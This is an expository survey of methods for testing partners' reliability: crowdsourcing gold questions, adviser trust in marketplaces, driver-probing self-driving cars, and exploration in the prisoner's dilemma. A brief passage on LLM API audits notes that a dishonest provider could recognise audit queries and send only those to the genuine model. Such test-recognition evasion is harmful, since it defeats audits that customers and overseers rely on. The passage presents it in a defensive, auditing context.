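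The 40 suppliers in the main experiment suited the assumption well. They spent the same amount on every opinion, sold to all buyers alike and did not compete for clients. Unlike a partner who retaliates, they could not refuse a customer who had tried a rival or respond to a slight by selling worse opinions. The buyer also learned the true value of each painting soon after buying an opinion on it, so every purchase gave a clear measurement of the seller's error. A buyer of legal or medical advice may wait years for that measurement or never get it, in which case a purchase teaches the buyer much less.

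## Testing workers and advisers before relying on them

In crowdsourcing, requesters rarely learn the right answers as promptly as agents did in the ART market. A requester pays many strangers small sums to label pictures or sort texts. Nobody yet knows the right labels, so an answer reveals little about the worker who gave it. Requesters therefore mix in gold questions, whose answers they already know. A gold question costs as much as any other but gives the requester no new label, so the requester pays for it only to learn about the worker.

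Requesters often fix the number of gold questions in advance. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that sets it at the square root of the number of answers a worker gives, or 10 gold questions for 100 answers. The crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower recommended making 10 to 20 per cent of the data gold. In *Self-Improving Crowdsourcing* (2018), Bragg objects that such a rule may test too much on simple tasks and too little on difficult ones, and that it treats a worker with a long good record like a newcomer. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) replaced fixed rules with a software agent that decides after every answer what to do with the worker next, which Bragg (2018) describes in full.

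### Test, assign or dismiss

The agent solves a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of repeated choice in which the chooser cannot see the true state and must act on its beliefs about it. Teacy and colleagues' buyer faced the same kind of problem, but each purchase gave it both income and knowledge. In Bragg's model, the agent gets income only from work and knowledge only from tests.

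A worker's hidden state consists of the worker's class, skilled or unskilled, which never changes, and whether the worker is still diligent. Every worker starts out diligent but has a small, fixed probability of lapsing after each question. A worker who lapses guesses at random from then on, answering yes-or-no questions correctly half the time. A worker may also leave after any question. Bragg tried models with more states and found that they performed only slightly better and needed far more data.

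At each step the agent can test the worker with a gold question, assign a question whose answer it does not know, or dismiss the worker and hire a replacement, about whom it knows only what is true of the worker pool in general. It finds out whether an answer is right only when it tests. A right answer to a work question earns 1 and a wrong one costs a penalty, so the agent has to estimate its earnings from its beliefs about the worker. The requester sets the penalty by naming the lowest acceptable accuracy, a*:

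penalty = a* ÷ (1 − a*)

A worker whose accuracy is exactly a* then earns the requester nothing on average. For example, a requester who wants at least 75 per cent accuracy sets a penalty of 3.

In Bragg's main simulations, half of all workers are skilled. Skilled workers are right 90 per cent of the time on average, and unskilled ones 60 per cent. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, a work question earns 0.6 on average with a skilled worker, loses 0.6 with an unskilled one and loses 1 with one who has lapsed. A question given to a new worker of unknown class therefore earns nothing on average. Leaving lapses aside, a right answer to the first test raises the probability that the worker is skilled from 0.5 to 0.6, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.2. After that wrong answer, the worker needs four right answers in a row to bring the probability above 0.5, whereas four right answers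 at the start would have raised it to 0.84.

The agent needs to keep testing workers because they can lapse, which makes old evidence less useful. If workers never lapsed, the agent would test only at the start, until further answers were unlikely to change its decision, and then assign work for as long as the worker stayed. Suppose instead that workers lapse with a probability of 1 per cent per question, and the agent is certain that a worker is currently skilled and diligent. After 20 questions, there is an 18 per cent chance that this worker has lapsed, and after 47 questions without a test, the agent should expect a loss from assigning another. Testing becomes worthwhile again well before then. In the simulations, the agent tested each new worker at the start and then included one test in every batch of about six questions. If the worker failed that test, the agent ran more.

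The agent starts without knowing how many workers are skilled, how accurate each class is, or how often workers lapse or leave. Learning this by trial and error would lead it to dismiss good workers, who might then give the requester bad ratings. It therefore begins with a fixed policy that asks four gold questions in every 20 and dismisses anyone below the required accuracy. It uses the results to estimate the unknown quantities. As spending rises from about 25 to 50 per cent of the budget, it applies its own policy to a growing share of the workers it hires.

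### How much the testing gained

With a budget of 4,000 questions, the learning agent earned significantly more than either the fixed policy or a policy that never tested workers, whether skilled workers made up 80, 50 or 20 per cent of the pool. In separate runs, its earnings over the last tenth of the budget did not differ significantly from those of an agent that knew the true numbers from the start. But learning those numbers reduced its total earnings, and when the requester wanted about 86 per cent accuracy, only the agent that already knew them finished with a positive total.

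Bragg then used answers that real Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had given to three sets of questions. For each question, the workers had to identify the Wikipedia entry that a phrase in a sentence referred to. The required accuracy was 85 per cent, and each policy could use as many questions as the data set had answers. The fixed policy gave each worker seven gold questions at the start and dismissed anyone who got more than one wrong.

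| Data set | Policy | Work answers | Accuracy (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | learning agent | 2,656 | 90.8 | 1,018 |
| LinWiki | fixed test at start | 2,895 | 87.5 | 482 |
| LinWiki | no tests | 3,857 | 79.8 | −1,347 |
| Rajpal | learning agent | 6,867 | 87.7 | 1,215 |
| Rajpal | fixed test at start | 7,629 | 86.8 | 903 |
| Rajpal | no tests | 8,885 | 84.9 | −62 |
| LinTag | learning agent | 1,253 | 79.6 | −440 |
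| LinTag | fixed test at start | 2,842 | 78.4 | −1,251 |
| LinTag | no tests | 3,999 | 76.3 | −2,320 |

The learning agent did best every time by collecting fewer and better answers. It gained most on LinWiki, where some inaccurate workers answered a large number of questions. In the other two sets, the poor workers mostly left early on their own, so there was less to gain by catching them. On LinTag, where few workers reached 85 per cent, the agent spent more than two-thirds of its budget on tests and still lost 440. It would have scored 0 by collecting nothing, but the model has no action for closing the job, since dismissing one worker always brings in another.

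These data could not show whether it helps to resume testing later, because they did not include when each worker gave each answer. Bragg therefore shuffled the answers and set the probability of a lapse to zero. Hettiachchi and colleagues provide more relevant evidence because they tested live workers, who drew boxes around the faces in photographs. Testing both at the start and at regular intervals maintained quality significantly better than doing either alone. However, the workers saw how they did after each gold question, so the questions also taught them. The best version, which adjusted the testing as it went and attached consequences to the results, improved accuracy by 7.5 per cent over a version without gold questions. Bragg also added a fourth action to the model, which lets the agent teach a worker a rule immediately after testing the worker on it.

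### Asking one adviser about another

Sometimes the agent cannot test the party it wants to rely on and has to ask others, who may lie. *A POMDP Based Approach to Optimally Select Sellers in Electronic Marketplaces* (Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang, 2014) models a buyer in this position. The buyer can ask an adviser about a seller, ask one adviser whether another is trustworthy, buy, or decide not to buy. *Reasoning about Advisors for Seller Selection in E-Marketplaces via POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Gokhale and Zhang, 2012) had introduced the option of asking about advisers.

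Information about an adviser can be worth paying for, even though it reveals nothing about the goods, because it affects how much the buyer can learn from that adviser's opinion of the seller. In the paper's example, a trustworthy adviser describes a seller correctly 90 per cent of the time, an adversarial one describes it wrongly 80 per cent of the time, and a random one is right half the time. A high-quality seller satisfies the buyer in 80 per cent of purchases and a low-quality one in 20 per cent. In the experiments, a satisfactory purchase earns 100 and an unsatisfactory one loses 100. Declining to buy earns 100 if the seller is low-quality and loses 100 if it is high-quality. An opinion about a seller costs 10, and one about an adviser costs 1.

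Suppose there is one seller, equally likely to be good or bad. Without advice, buying and declining are both worth 0 on average. The table shows how much one opinion about the seller adds to that value, before subtracting the opinion's cost. In the first row, the adviser is equally likely to be trustworthy or adversarial.

| What the buyer knows of the adviser | Chance of a good seller after praise | After criticism | Value of the opinion |
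|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.55 | 0.45 | 8 |
| trustworthy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 64 |
| adversarial | 0.20 | 0.80 | 48 |
| random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A buyer who knows nothing about the adviser should not pay 10 for an opinion worth 8. If the buyer could first learn for certain whether the adviser was honest or a liar, the same opinion would be worth 56 on average. A known liar is nearly as useful as an honest adviser, because the buyer can believe the opposite of what the liar says.

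Information about an adviser comes from another adviser, who may also be lying. Irissappane and colleagues work through a policy in which a buyer asks two advisers a total of four questions about each other. If all four answers are "trustworthy", the advisers are almost certainly either both honest or both lying, since two liars also vouch for each other. The buyer then assigns a probability of about 0.6 to both being honest and 0.4 to both lying. Honesty is more probable only because the model assumes that honest advisers are more consistent. Even so, the answers raise the value of an opinion about the seller from 8 to about 21, which covers its price of 10 and the 4 spent on questions.

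Three of those four questions are the same one, put to the same adviser, and the model treats each reply as new evidence. A real adviser would probably repeat the first answer, so asking again would provide much less information.

The researchers tested the buyer in a modified ART testbed, where paintings are of either high or low quality and advisers learn the truth before deciding whether to pass it on. Two established methods, TRAVOS and Personalized, asked all five advisers about the seller and followed the majority. When adversarial advisers were in the minority, both methods were always right. The new buyer made more mistakes but finished with more money because it bought fewer opinions. Neither established method was designed to limit how many questions it asks, so a fairer comparison is with an older planner that weighs costs but trusts all advisers equally and picks one at random.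 With adversarial advisers and a single purchase to make, the older planner earned more than the new buyer.

Over ten rounds, the new buyer did better than all the others. It could compare what advisers had told it with how its purchases turned out. With two adversarial advisers in the market, its accuracy rose from 95 to 99 per cent, while the older planner, which never learned whom to ask, remained near 60 per cent. The new buyer also earned the most under all five combinations of prices tested, including one in which both kinds of question cost 10. Its main drawback was computing time, which grew from 10 seconds with two advisers to 53 minutes with ten.

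### Exploring by quota

Most systems for choosing partners avoid such calculations. Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, finds that the most common rule is to choose the partner with the highest reputation. One alternative Yu describes, by Muñoz and colleagues, sorts partners into four groups by how well the agent knows them. If the best-known group contains enough partners with good reputations, the agent chooses only from that group. Otherwise it sets aside a number of rounds for getting to know the others. In a method by Hoogendoorn and colleagues, the agent keeps a slow-moving and a fast-moving trust score for each partner. The further apart the scores are on average, the more the agent explores. When they agree, it always chooses the partner with the highest reputation.

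As Yu describes them, neither rule calculates whether the information an agent might gain is worth what it takes to get. Hoogendoorn's agent also waits until it sees behaviour change, whereas Bragg's tests a worker because a change could have gone unseen. An advantage of quotas is that they require no prior model of the partners. Bragg's agent therefore starts with a quota, using data from the regular gold questions to build its model.

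### Workers who recognise the test

A gold question tests a worker's skill only if the worker cannot tell it from the ordinary questions, since an unskilled worker who recognises it can look up the answer. Gold questions are hard to keep secret because they are scarce and have to be reused. Suppose a job has 1,600 ordinary questions that need three answers each, and every worker answers 16 of them along with 4 gold questions from a pool of 40. The job needs 300 workers, so each gold question appears 30 times, compared with three times for each ordinary question. Workers who compare the questions they were given can soon identify the gold ones by how often they recur.

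Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a system in which a browser plug-in sends questions to a shared server, which works out which ones are probably gold. They tested it on data from a commercial platform. The workers who used it spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. The test is still unreliable, because a worker's score on the gold questions then overstates the quality of the rest. Bragg mentions a more damaging version, in which workers identify the gold questions and write bots that answer those correctly and everything else at random.

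One remedy is to make more gold questions. Oleson and colleagues generate them automatically by altering items whose labels are already known, which makes each question less likely to recur. But Checco and colleagues found that their attack still worked against automatically generated questions. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) advises against hiding only a few gold questions in a large batch, because workers can identify them together. Hettiachchi and colleagues instead used gold questions openly as feedback, which helps workers who want to do well but does less to expose those who don't.

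A requester can also choose what to test after the worker has answered. Hung and colleagues, whose work Hettiachchi and colleagues summarise, collect the answers first and then calculate which ones an expert should check. Workers therefore have no gold questions to recognise while they answer. The requester pays for the expert's time instead of for writing questions in advance.

### Language models as workers

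Requesters now give much of this work to language models, and a test designed for people may not suit models. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers paid almost £800 for human judgements of machine-written summaries and included a deliberately simple attention check. Only 24 per cent of the crowd workers passed it, while Gemma3 and o3-mini both did. The check was good at catching inattentive people, but passing it was little evidence of the models' judgement, since they still had trouble with subtler errors. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) states more generally that an estimate of a model's reliability is only as good as the reference answers and inputs behind it. An exact checker may establish that GPT-4 produces valid plans for 40 per cent of a set of block-stacking puzzles, but that figure does not apply to other kinds of work.

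Customers who reach a model through a company's servers also face the risk that the company may secretly substitute a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines the obvious test of sending standard benchmark questions and comparing the score with the published one. This usually exposes a much weaker substitute. It works less well against a compressed copy of the right model, whose score may be almost the same, or when the provider does not disclose the setting that controls how random the answers are. Benchmark questions are also easy to recognise, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could detect specially constructed queries and send only those to the genuine model.

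*API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether individual responses are unusual for the advertised model across the range of settings that an honest provider might use. The audit does not depend on whether answers are right or wrong. On 26 honest services, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. When a provider used a substitute model for one request in ten, the audit had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 test settings.

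Choosing between several models is easier, because a requester can have all of them answer the same questions and pay for the correct answers to only a few. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) applies this to a stream of prompts. After receiving all the models' responses to a prompt, the system decides whether to buy a reference answer, and once its budget runs out, it relies on the model that looks best. As with Hung and colleagues' expert, no model can predict which of its responses will be tested. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) selects questions by how much information their correct answers are expected to give about which model is best, the fact on which the requester's choice depends. The method can still buy too many answers to distinguish two models that are almost equally good.

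## A self-driving car that nudges a driver to see how the driver reacts

A self-driving car cannot question the driver in the next lane the way a requester can test a worker with a gold question. It can only watch the driver, or make a move and see how the driver responds. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) designed a planner that chooses moves to find out whether a human driver is attentive or distracted. Distraction matters for trustworthiness, even though it is not dishonesty, because a driver who is looking at a phone can't be relied on to make room.

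### A reward function for each type

Sadigh and colleagues assume that drivers steer, brake and accelerate to collect reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as staying in lane, keeping up speed and keeping clear of other cars. The researchers estimated the weights from people's driving in a simulator using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. They then adjusted the weight on avoiding collisions to model two types of driver, setting it high for attentive drivers and low for distracted ones.

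Drivers in the model do not always make the best move. The probability of an action depends on its reward for that type of driver:

P(action | situation, car's move, type) ∝ e^(reward)

An action therefore becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls. After each reaction, the car uses these probabilities to update its belief by Bayes' rule.

Ideally, the car would solve a POMDP, as Bragg's testing agent did, and probe exactly as much as its driving required. Sadigh and colleagues considered this impossible to compute for cars with continuously varying positions and speeds, so they gave the car a simpler objective. It maximises the expected value of

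H(belief now) − H(belief afterwards) + λ × driving reward

where H is entropy, so that the first two terms are the information gain. The driving reward covers the car's ordinary aims, including avoiding collisions. The weight λ, which the researchers set by experiment, determines how much those aims count against learning. The car plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. To predict reactions quickly, it assumes that the driver knows its planned moves in advance and responds in whatever way earns that driver the most.

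One of the planner's manoeuvres is to edge towards the lane of a driver alongside. Suppose the driver can either hold speed or slow down, and that when the lane is clear, the reward for holding speed is 1 higher than for slowing down. If the car stays in its own lane, attentive and distracted drivers both hold speed with probability 0.73, so the car learns nothing about which type the driver is. If it edges over, a driver who holds speed comes close to hitting it. Suppose this lowers an attentive driver's reward by 3 and a distracted driver's by 0.5. The attentive driver now slows down with probability 0.88 and the distracted one with probability 0.38. Starting from even odds, the car's probability that the driver is attentive rises to 0.70 if the driver slows down and falls to 0.16 if not. The nudge has an expected information gain of 0.21 bits. The two types differ only in how much they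 care about collisions, and this hardly affects their driving until a collision becomes possible.

The planner found two other manoeuvres by the same calculation. The car braked in front of a driver following it, and it inched into an intersection where another driver was waiting to cross.

An attentive driver may also respond to the nudge by speeding up to keep the car out. Slowing down and speeding up both show that the driver has noticed the car, but only slowing down makes room. To merge, the car has to estimate the driver's willingness to make room as well as their attention, and the two driver types on the list differ only in attention.

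### Simulated drivers and eight real ones

Sadigh and colleagues compared the probing car with a passive one, which drove to avoid collisions and used whatever the driver did to update its estimate of whether the driver was attentive or distracted. With simulated drivers who followed the model exactly, the probing car's estimate was more accurate in all three manoeuvres and for both types of driver. The passive car sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive, or the reverse.

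Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each encountered both cars, sometimes while watching the road and sometimes while playing a game on a phone. Across both cars, the average estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for drivers playing the game. The probing car's estimates were more accurate than the passive car's for both kinds of driver. Attentive people left more space when the probing car nudged in or braked, and slowed down when it inched into the intersection. Attentive and distracted people drove much more alike when the car was passive.

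The reported statistics are very strong for a study of eight people (F = 1,444.8 for the key comparison), presumably because the analysis counted many moments from each drive separately. Those moments are not independent, so the statistics overstate the strength of the evidence. The direction of the result is more convincing because it was the same in every manoeuvre and matched the simulations.

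### Finding out what a driver wants and changing what the driver does

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, studied a car that first probes a driver and then uses what it has learned to influence that driver. The hidden trait is the speed the driver would like to travel at or, in a second scenario, the distance the driver likes to keep from the car in front. The car starts with 30 possible values, all equally likely. It chooses moves that maximise the expected Jensen–Shannon divergence between its present belief b and the belief b′ that it predicts for the end of a five-second plan:

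D(b, b′) = ½ KL(b ‖ m) + ½ KL(b′ ‖ m)

Here m is the average of the two beliefs, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. D is zero if the belief does not change and is at most one bit.

The divergence and entropy objectives differ when a car turns out to have been too confident. Suppose a car is 90 per cent sure that a driver is attentive, nudges in as before, and sees the driver hold speed. Its probability that the driver is attentive falls to 63 per cent, and its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.95 bits. This result is a loss under the entropy objective but a gain under the divergence objective, because the belief has moved. Averaged over all possible results, informative probes both lower entropy and move the belief, so the two objectives will often favour similar moves.

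In the first simulation, a driver who would like to travel at 25 metres per second follows the self-driving car at 20. If the car only observes, the driver keeps pace with it, and after 50 seconds the car's best estimate of the driver's preferred speed is 19.86. If the car alternates five seconds of probing with five of watching, its estimate rises to 23.56. This is still too low, but it is above 23, the threshold for moving the driver into the faster lane. The car then slows down beside a gap in that lane and blocks the driver, who changes lanes and ends up travelling 20 per cent faster.

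In the second simulation, the lane is about to end, and the car has to open a gap in the next lane for the driver behind it. After probing, it estimates that the driver wants about 48 metres of space, while the passive car estimates 109. The average at that speed on a real US highway is about 42 metres. Because the probing car opens a smaller gap, the surrounding traffic brakes and accelerates 38 per cent less.

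In the first simulation, the driver wants to travel at 25 metres per second throughout. Probing changes what the car believes about that wish, and blocking makes the driver change lanes, but neither changes the wish itself. In other cases, a probe can alter the disposition it is meant to reveal. Sadigh and colleagues mention a defensive driver who becomes more aggressive after a car probes them. This change may soon stop mattering between strangers on a highway, but it could permanently damage a relationship between partners who will meet again.

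*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) uses a single objective that rewards the car both for reducing its uncertainty and for steering the encounter towards a safe, cooperative pattern. In one simulated merge, the car's belief about the other driver shifts from aggressive to neutral and then to cooperative as the driver gives way. At an intersection, the other driver takes the car's small forward moves as a commitment to cross first, and yields.

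Yielding under such pressure resolves the encounter but may reveal little about the driver, since aggressive drivers may also give way to a car that has clearly committed itself. Bayes' rule accounts for this only if the model specifies how each type of driver responds to pressure. This matters if the car must predict how the driver will treat the next vehicle, but not if it only has to get through. The combined approach got through more often in simulation, completing 96 per cent of merges and 94 per cent of crossings over 500 runs of each scenario, compared with 82 and 78 per cent for the method of Wang, Lyu and Dolan.

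### Facts that change no decision

A car that seeks information gain may probe needlessly, because information can count as a gain even when it changes no decision. In Sadigh and colleagues' highway scenario, the passive car stays in its own lane and doesn't interfere with the driver beside it. If the car has no reason to leave that lane, the driver's attentiveness will seldom affect what it should do, but the probing car still nudges into the driver's lane. The experiments measured how accurate the car's belief was, but not whether it drove better as a result. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the driver's state is not the final goal, and they do not claim that their method solves the wider driving problem better.

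Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, measured how seeking information affects a task. In a simulated kitchen, a robot and a person took turns preparing one of 30 dishes, and only the person knew which. The average dish needed 18.7 steps. A version of the information-gain method adapted for cooking added 7.02 steps. Ghose and colleagues' planner, which also penalised actions that were unlikely to help with the dish, added only 0.70. For instance, when it was unsure whether the person was making a parfait or oatmeal, it could fetch a spoon, which both dishes require, and then see whether the person went for sugar or salt. A method that updated its belief but never chose an action for what it might reveal added 11 steps, so both ways of seeking information were better than not seeking it.

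Another remedy is to remove the separate reward for information. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) does this by using the Bellman equation that Teacy and colleagues' buyer started from, in which information counts only if it improves later choices. For several types of driver and several possible reactions, the planner computes what the car would believe after each reaction and chooses later moves to suit those beliefs. To limit computation, it allows for new learning only in the first few steps of each plan.

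In simulated overtaking, with 100 runs for each setting of each planner, Hu and Fisac's planner consistently scored better on the driving objective than one with a carefully tuned information-gain term. In one run, the planner with the information term learned about the driver early but failed to find the quicker pass on the right. A planner not designed to learn about the driver remained stuck behind a driver who would have made room. The main drawback of Hu and Fisac's planner is computing time. It took 0.48 seconds per decision with one other person and about 4 seconds with three, both longer than the simulation's 0.2-second steps. The planner with the information term was no faster.

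*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) continues research on this approach with a car that accelerates early while joining a highway from a ramp, to see whether another driver will yield. The car briefly departs from its preferred course because knowing the answer should help it choose better actions later.

A simpler remedy keeps the information term but lets it fade. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, define a quantity called clarity as 1 ÷ (1 + variance), where the variance is that of the car's belief about the driver. They penalise the car in proportion to 1 − clarity and prove that, apart from errors in solving the equations, probing can never add more to the car's planned cost than

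weight on information × (1 − clarity)

At a variance of 1, this limit is half the weight, and at a variance of 0.1 it is about a tenth. The car therefore probes less as it learns about the driver, and eventually stops without needing a fixed cut-off. But the term doesn't account for whether the car needs the information, so the car would still sacrifice something, though never more than the limit, to learn a fact it had no use for.

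The proof also assumes, as Sadigh and colleagues do, that the driver does not change during the encounter, but a distracted driver can look up from the phone at any moment. Hu and Fisac's model allows such changes. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) addresses the same problem for robots whose human partners may switch goals halfway through a task. The robot favours actions that would help with only a few of the remaining goals, since an action that helps with nearly all of them, or none, reveals little.

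### Risk to the driver

A nudge can injure the driver it tests, whereas a gold question costs the requester money. The probe relies partly on this danger, because attentive and distracted drivers behave differently only when there is something to collide with. Distracted drivers reveal themselves by failing to get out of the way, so the test is most dangerous for the drivers it is meant to detect. The drivers have not agreed to the test, and Sadigh and colleagues did not study how people feel about being probed.

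Waiting affects other people too. *Active Probing with Multimodal Predictions for Motion Planning* (Gadginmath, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that brakes until the surrounding drivers have made their intentions clear, and notes that this can cause congestion and abrupt braking. Human drivers also nudge into lanes to see who will let them in. These are good reasons to compare the risk of a probe with the risk of waiting, but they justify probing only when the car needs the information, because otherwise the nudge exposes someone to danger for no benefit.

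The first safeguard is the driving reward. In the user study, the car moved back into its own lane when the driver turned out to be distracted, braked less sharply in front of distracted drivers, and reversed at the intersection to let them pass. But λ only weights danger against information gain, so a large enough gain can outweigh the danger. The car also calculates the driving reward from its current belief, so if it mistakes a distracted driver for an attentive one, it will underestimate the risk.

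Other safeguards limit the risk the car can take. Hu and Fisac describe a shield that overrides the planner whenever its next move could lead to a crash, whatever the model predicts about the driver. They also describe a cap on the probability of a collision and a penalty for coming too close, and they used the penalty in their own simulations. Gadginmath and colleagues use a risk threshold to prevent dangerous probes, and Chakravarty and colleagues limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of predicted outcomes.

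Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu make the required safety margin depend on what the car knows:

required margin = basic margin + κ × variance of the belief

The constant κ sets how much extra room the car leaves when it is uncertain. The car must be most careful at the beginning, when it also has the most to learn. In 500 simulated merges, this planner collided in 1.2 per cent of runs, compared with 3.0 per cent for a reimplementation of Sadigh and colleagues' approach. The best of the other planners collided in 1.4 per cent, one more crash than this planner. The researchers also tested reduced versions of their planner in 2,880 runs that varied the driver's aggressiveness and the quality of the car's sensors.

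| Planner | Manoeuvres completed (%) | Collisions (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores uncertainty | 78.4 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| fixed safety margin | 86.7 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| probes, without adaptive margin | 88.2 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| probes, with adaptive margin | 92.9 | 0.9 | 5.6 |

The adaptive margin cut the probing car's collision rate by more than half. But the planner with a fixed margin had the fewest collisions, even though it gained the least information about the drivers. Compared with that planner, the full version saved 2.3 seconds and completed more manoeuvres, but its collision rate was 0.9 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. Much of the benefit goes to the car's passengers, while the other driver shares the risk of a crash.

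Limits based on predicted behaviour also depend on the model of the driver. Chakravarty and colleagues report that in dense, very fast traffic, their probes sometimes failed to expose aggressive drivers, and the car proceeded and crashed. In 2018, Albrecht and Stone had listed safe exploration among the open problems of agent modelling.

Simulated drivers follow fixed rules, so they can't learn to mislead the car. A real driver might learn that the car backs off from anyone who seems distracted, and could then go first at every intersection by pretending not to see it.

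## Testing an unknown partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A business partner who resents being tested can withhold cooperation for years, unlike a driver who resents a nudge but soon drives away. Researchers often study such lasting reactions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round. *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) uses a version in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 1.

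In a single round, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. In a repeated game, a partner can answer defection with defection, which makes it profitable to cooperate with that partner. At the start, the agent doesn't know whether its partner will retaliate, always cooperate, or always defect.

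### Partners as simple machines

In *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, Carmel and Markovitch (1996) assumed that the partner's strategy is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state fixes the partner's next move, and the agent's move determines which state comes next. An unconditional cooperator needs only one state. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs one state for cooperating and one for defecting, and can move back and forth between them. Grim trigger also has two states, but after the agent's first defection it enters the defecting state and stays there.

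Carmel and Markovitch's method infers an automaton from the partner's behaviour and then works out the best strategy against it. Albrecht and Stone note that this problem is NP-complete in general, even if an approximate answer will do, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast when the automaton is large. Even with enough computing power, an agent may lack the evidence to identify its partner. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, for example, the unconditional cooperator, tit for tat and grim trigger all fit the record. An agent that adopted the smallest automaton consistent with those rounds would conclude that its partner cooperates unconditionally, and would start to defect.

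The agent can tell such partners apart only by trying moves it has not yet made. *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), also by Carmel and Markovitch, combined the learning method with an exploration strategy. In their experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agent did better than both agents with fixed strategies and agents that learned by trial and error without modeling the partner. Exploration significantly improved its results.

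### Looking several moves ahead

A year later, in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (1998), Carmel and Markovitch replaced the single model with a weighted set of candidate models, which amounts to a belief about the partner's type. The agent judges each move by how much it adds, over the long run, to the agent's payoff and knowledge of the partner.

The agent plans by working through possible futures. For each move it could make, it predicts how every candidate would reply. After each possible reply, it updates the weights and moves each candidate into the state that the agent's own move would produce. It repeats this for its next move, using the new weights and states, and then chooses the first move of the plan with the highest expected payoff. This is the art buyer's Bellman equation with one addition, which is that a move changes the partner's state as well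 as what the agent knows. The one-step information bonus in the art market left out the effect on the partner.

When each player has two moves, there are about a million possible sequences of play over ten rounds. Carmel and Markovitch give an efficient algorithm that finds an almost optimal answer for a given set of candidates. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, it did better than the other exploration methods they tried.

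A simpler way to explore is to make an occasional random move. In a market of indifferent sellers, a random purchase wastes one payment. According to Albrecht and Stone, who draw on Carmel and Markovitch's *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (1999), random exploration ignores the risk that a move will influence the partner in unintended ways. An agent that cooperates but defects at random in 5 per cent of rounds will provoke more than half of its grim partners by round 14. Random moves also rarely uncover behaviour that depends on a sequence of moves. If a partner starts cooperating only after two cooperative moves in a row, an agent that usually defects and cooperates at random 5 per cent of the time has a 1 in 400 chance of making those moves in any given pair of rounds.

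### A test that the agent cannot take back

Chakraborty and Stone show that no learner can play optimally against every partner. Suppose the partner is either an unconditional cooperator or a grim player, which cooperates until the agent defects and then always defects. The best strategy is to defect in every round against the cooperator, earning 4, and to cooperate in every round against the grim player, earning 3. Both partners cooperate as long as the agent does, so the agent can tell them apart only by defecting. If the partner is grim, that defection permanently ends cooperation.

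The argument rules out a guarantee of optimal play, but an agent can still ask whether the test raises its expected payoff. Suppose it discounts each later round by a factor of 0.9, which could also represent a 90 per cent chance that the game continues after each round. A steady payoff is worth ten times its amount per round, so permanent cooperation is worth 30 with either partner.

Now let the agent defect once and go on defecting if the partner does not punish it. Against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 4 for ever, which is worth 40. Against a grim player, it earns 4 once and then 2 for ever, which is worth 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. If p is the probability that the partner cooperates unconditionally, the test beats steady cooperation when

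40p + 22(1 − p) > 30

which means that p must exceed 8/18, or about 0.44. Waiting does not help the agent decide, because further rounds of cooperation leave p unchanged.

The test reveals the partner's type with certainty, but the agent defects from then on whatever the result. Defecting exploits an unconditional cooperator, and it is also the best response to a grim player who is already defecting. The information therefore has no value by Howard's measure, because the agent would earn as much if it ignored the partner's replies. At p = 0.5, the expected payoff from testing is 31. An agent that learned the partner's type from a clairvoyant before its first move would expect 35, because it would never provoke a grim partner. An agent that could experiment on a copy of its partner would have the same advantage.

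The test loses much less if the alternative to the unconditional cooperator is tit for tat, which is more forgiving than grim trigger. The agent can defect in the first round, then cooperate in the second and see how the partner responds to the defection. If the partner cooperates in the second round, the agent defects from then on, and the plan is worth 39.1. If the partner defects, the agent keeps cooperating, tit for tat returns to cooperation in the third round, and the plan is worth 29.2. The test loses only 0.8 against tit for tat, compared with 8 against grim trigger, and is worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.08.

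### Starting again with someone similar

To deal with irreversible tests, Chakraborty and Stone have the agent use what it learned from one partner when it meets the next. Their examples include online auctions, where an auctioneer sells one item after another to the same pool of bidders. Each sale starts anew, but the auctioneer remembers how earlier bidders behaved.

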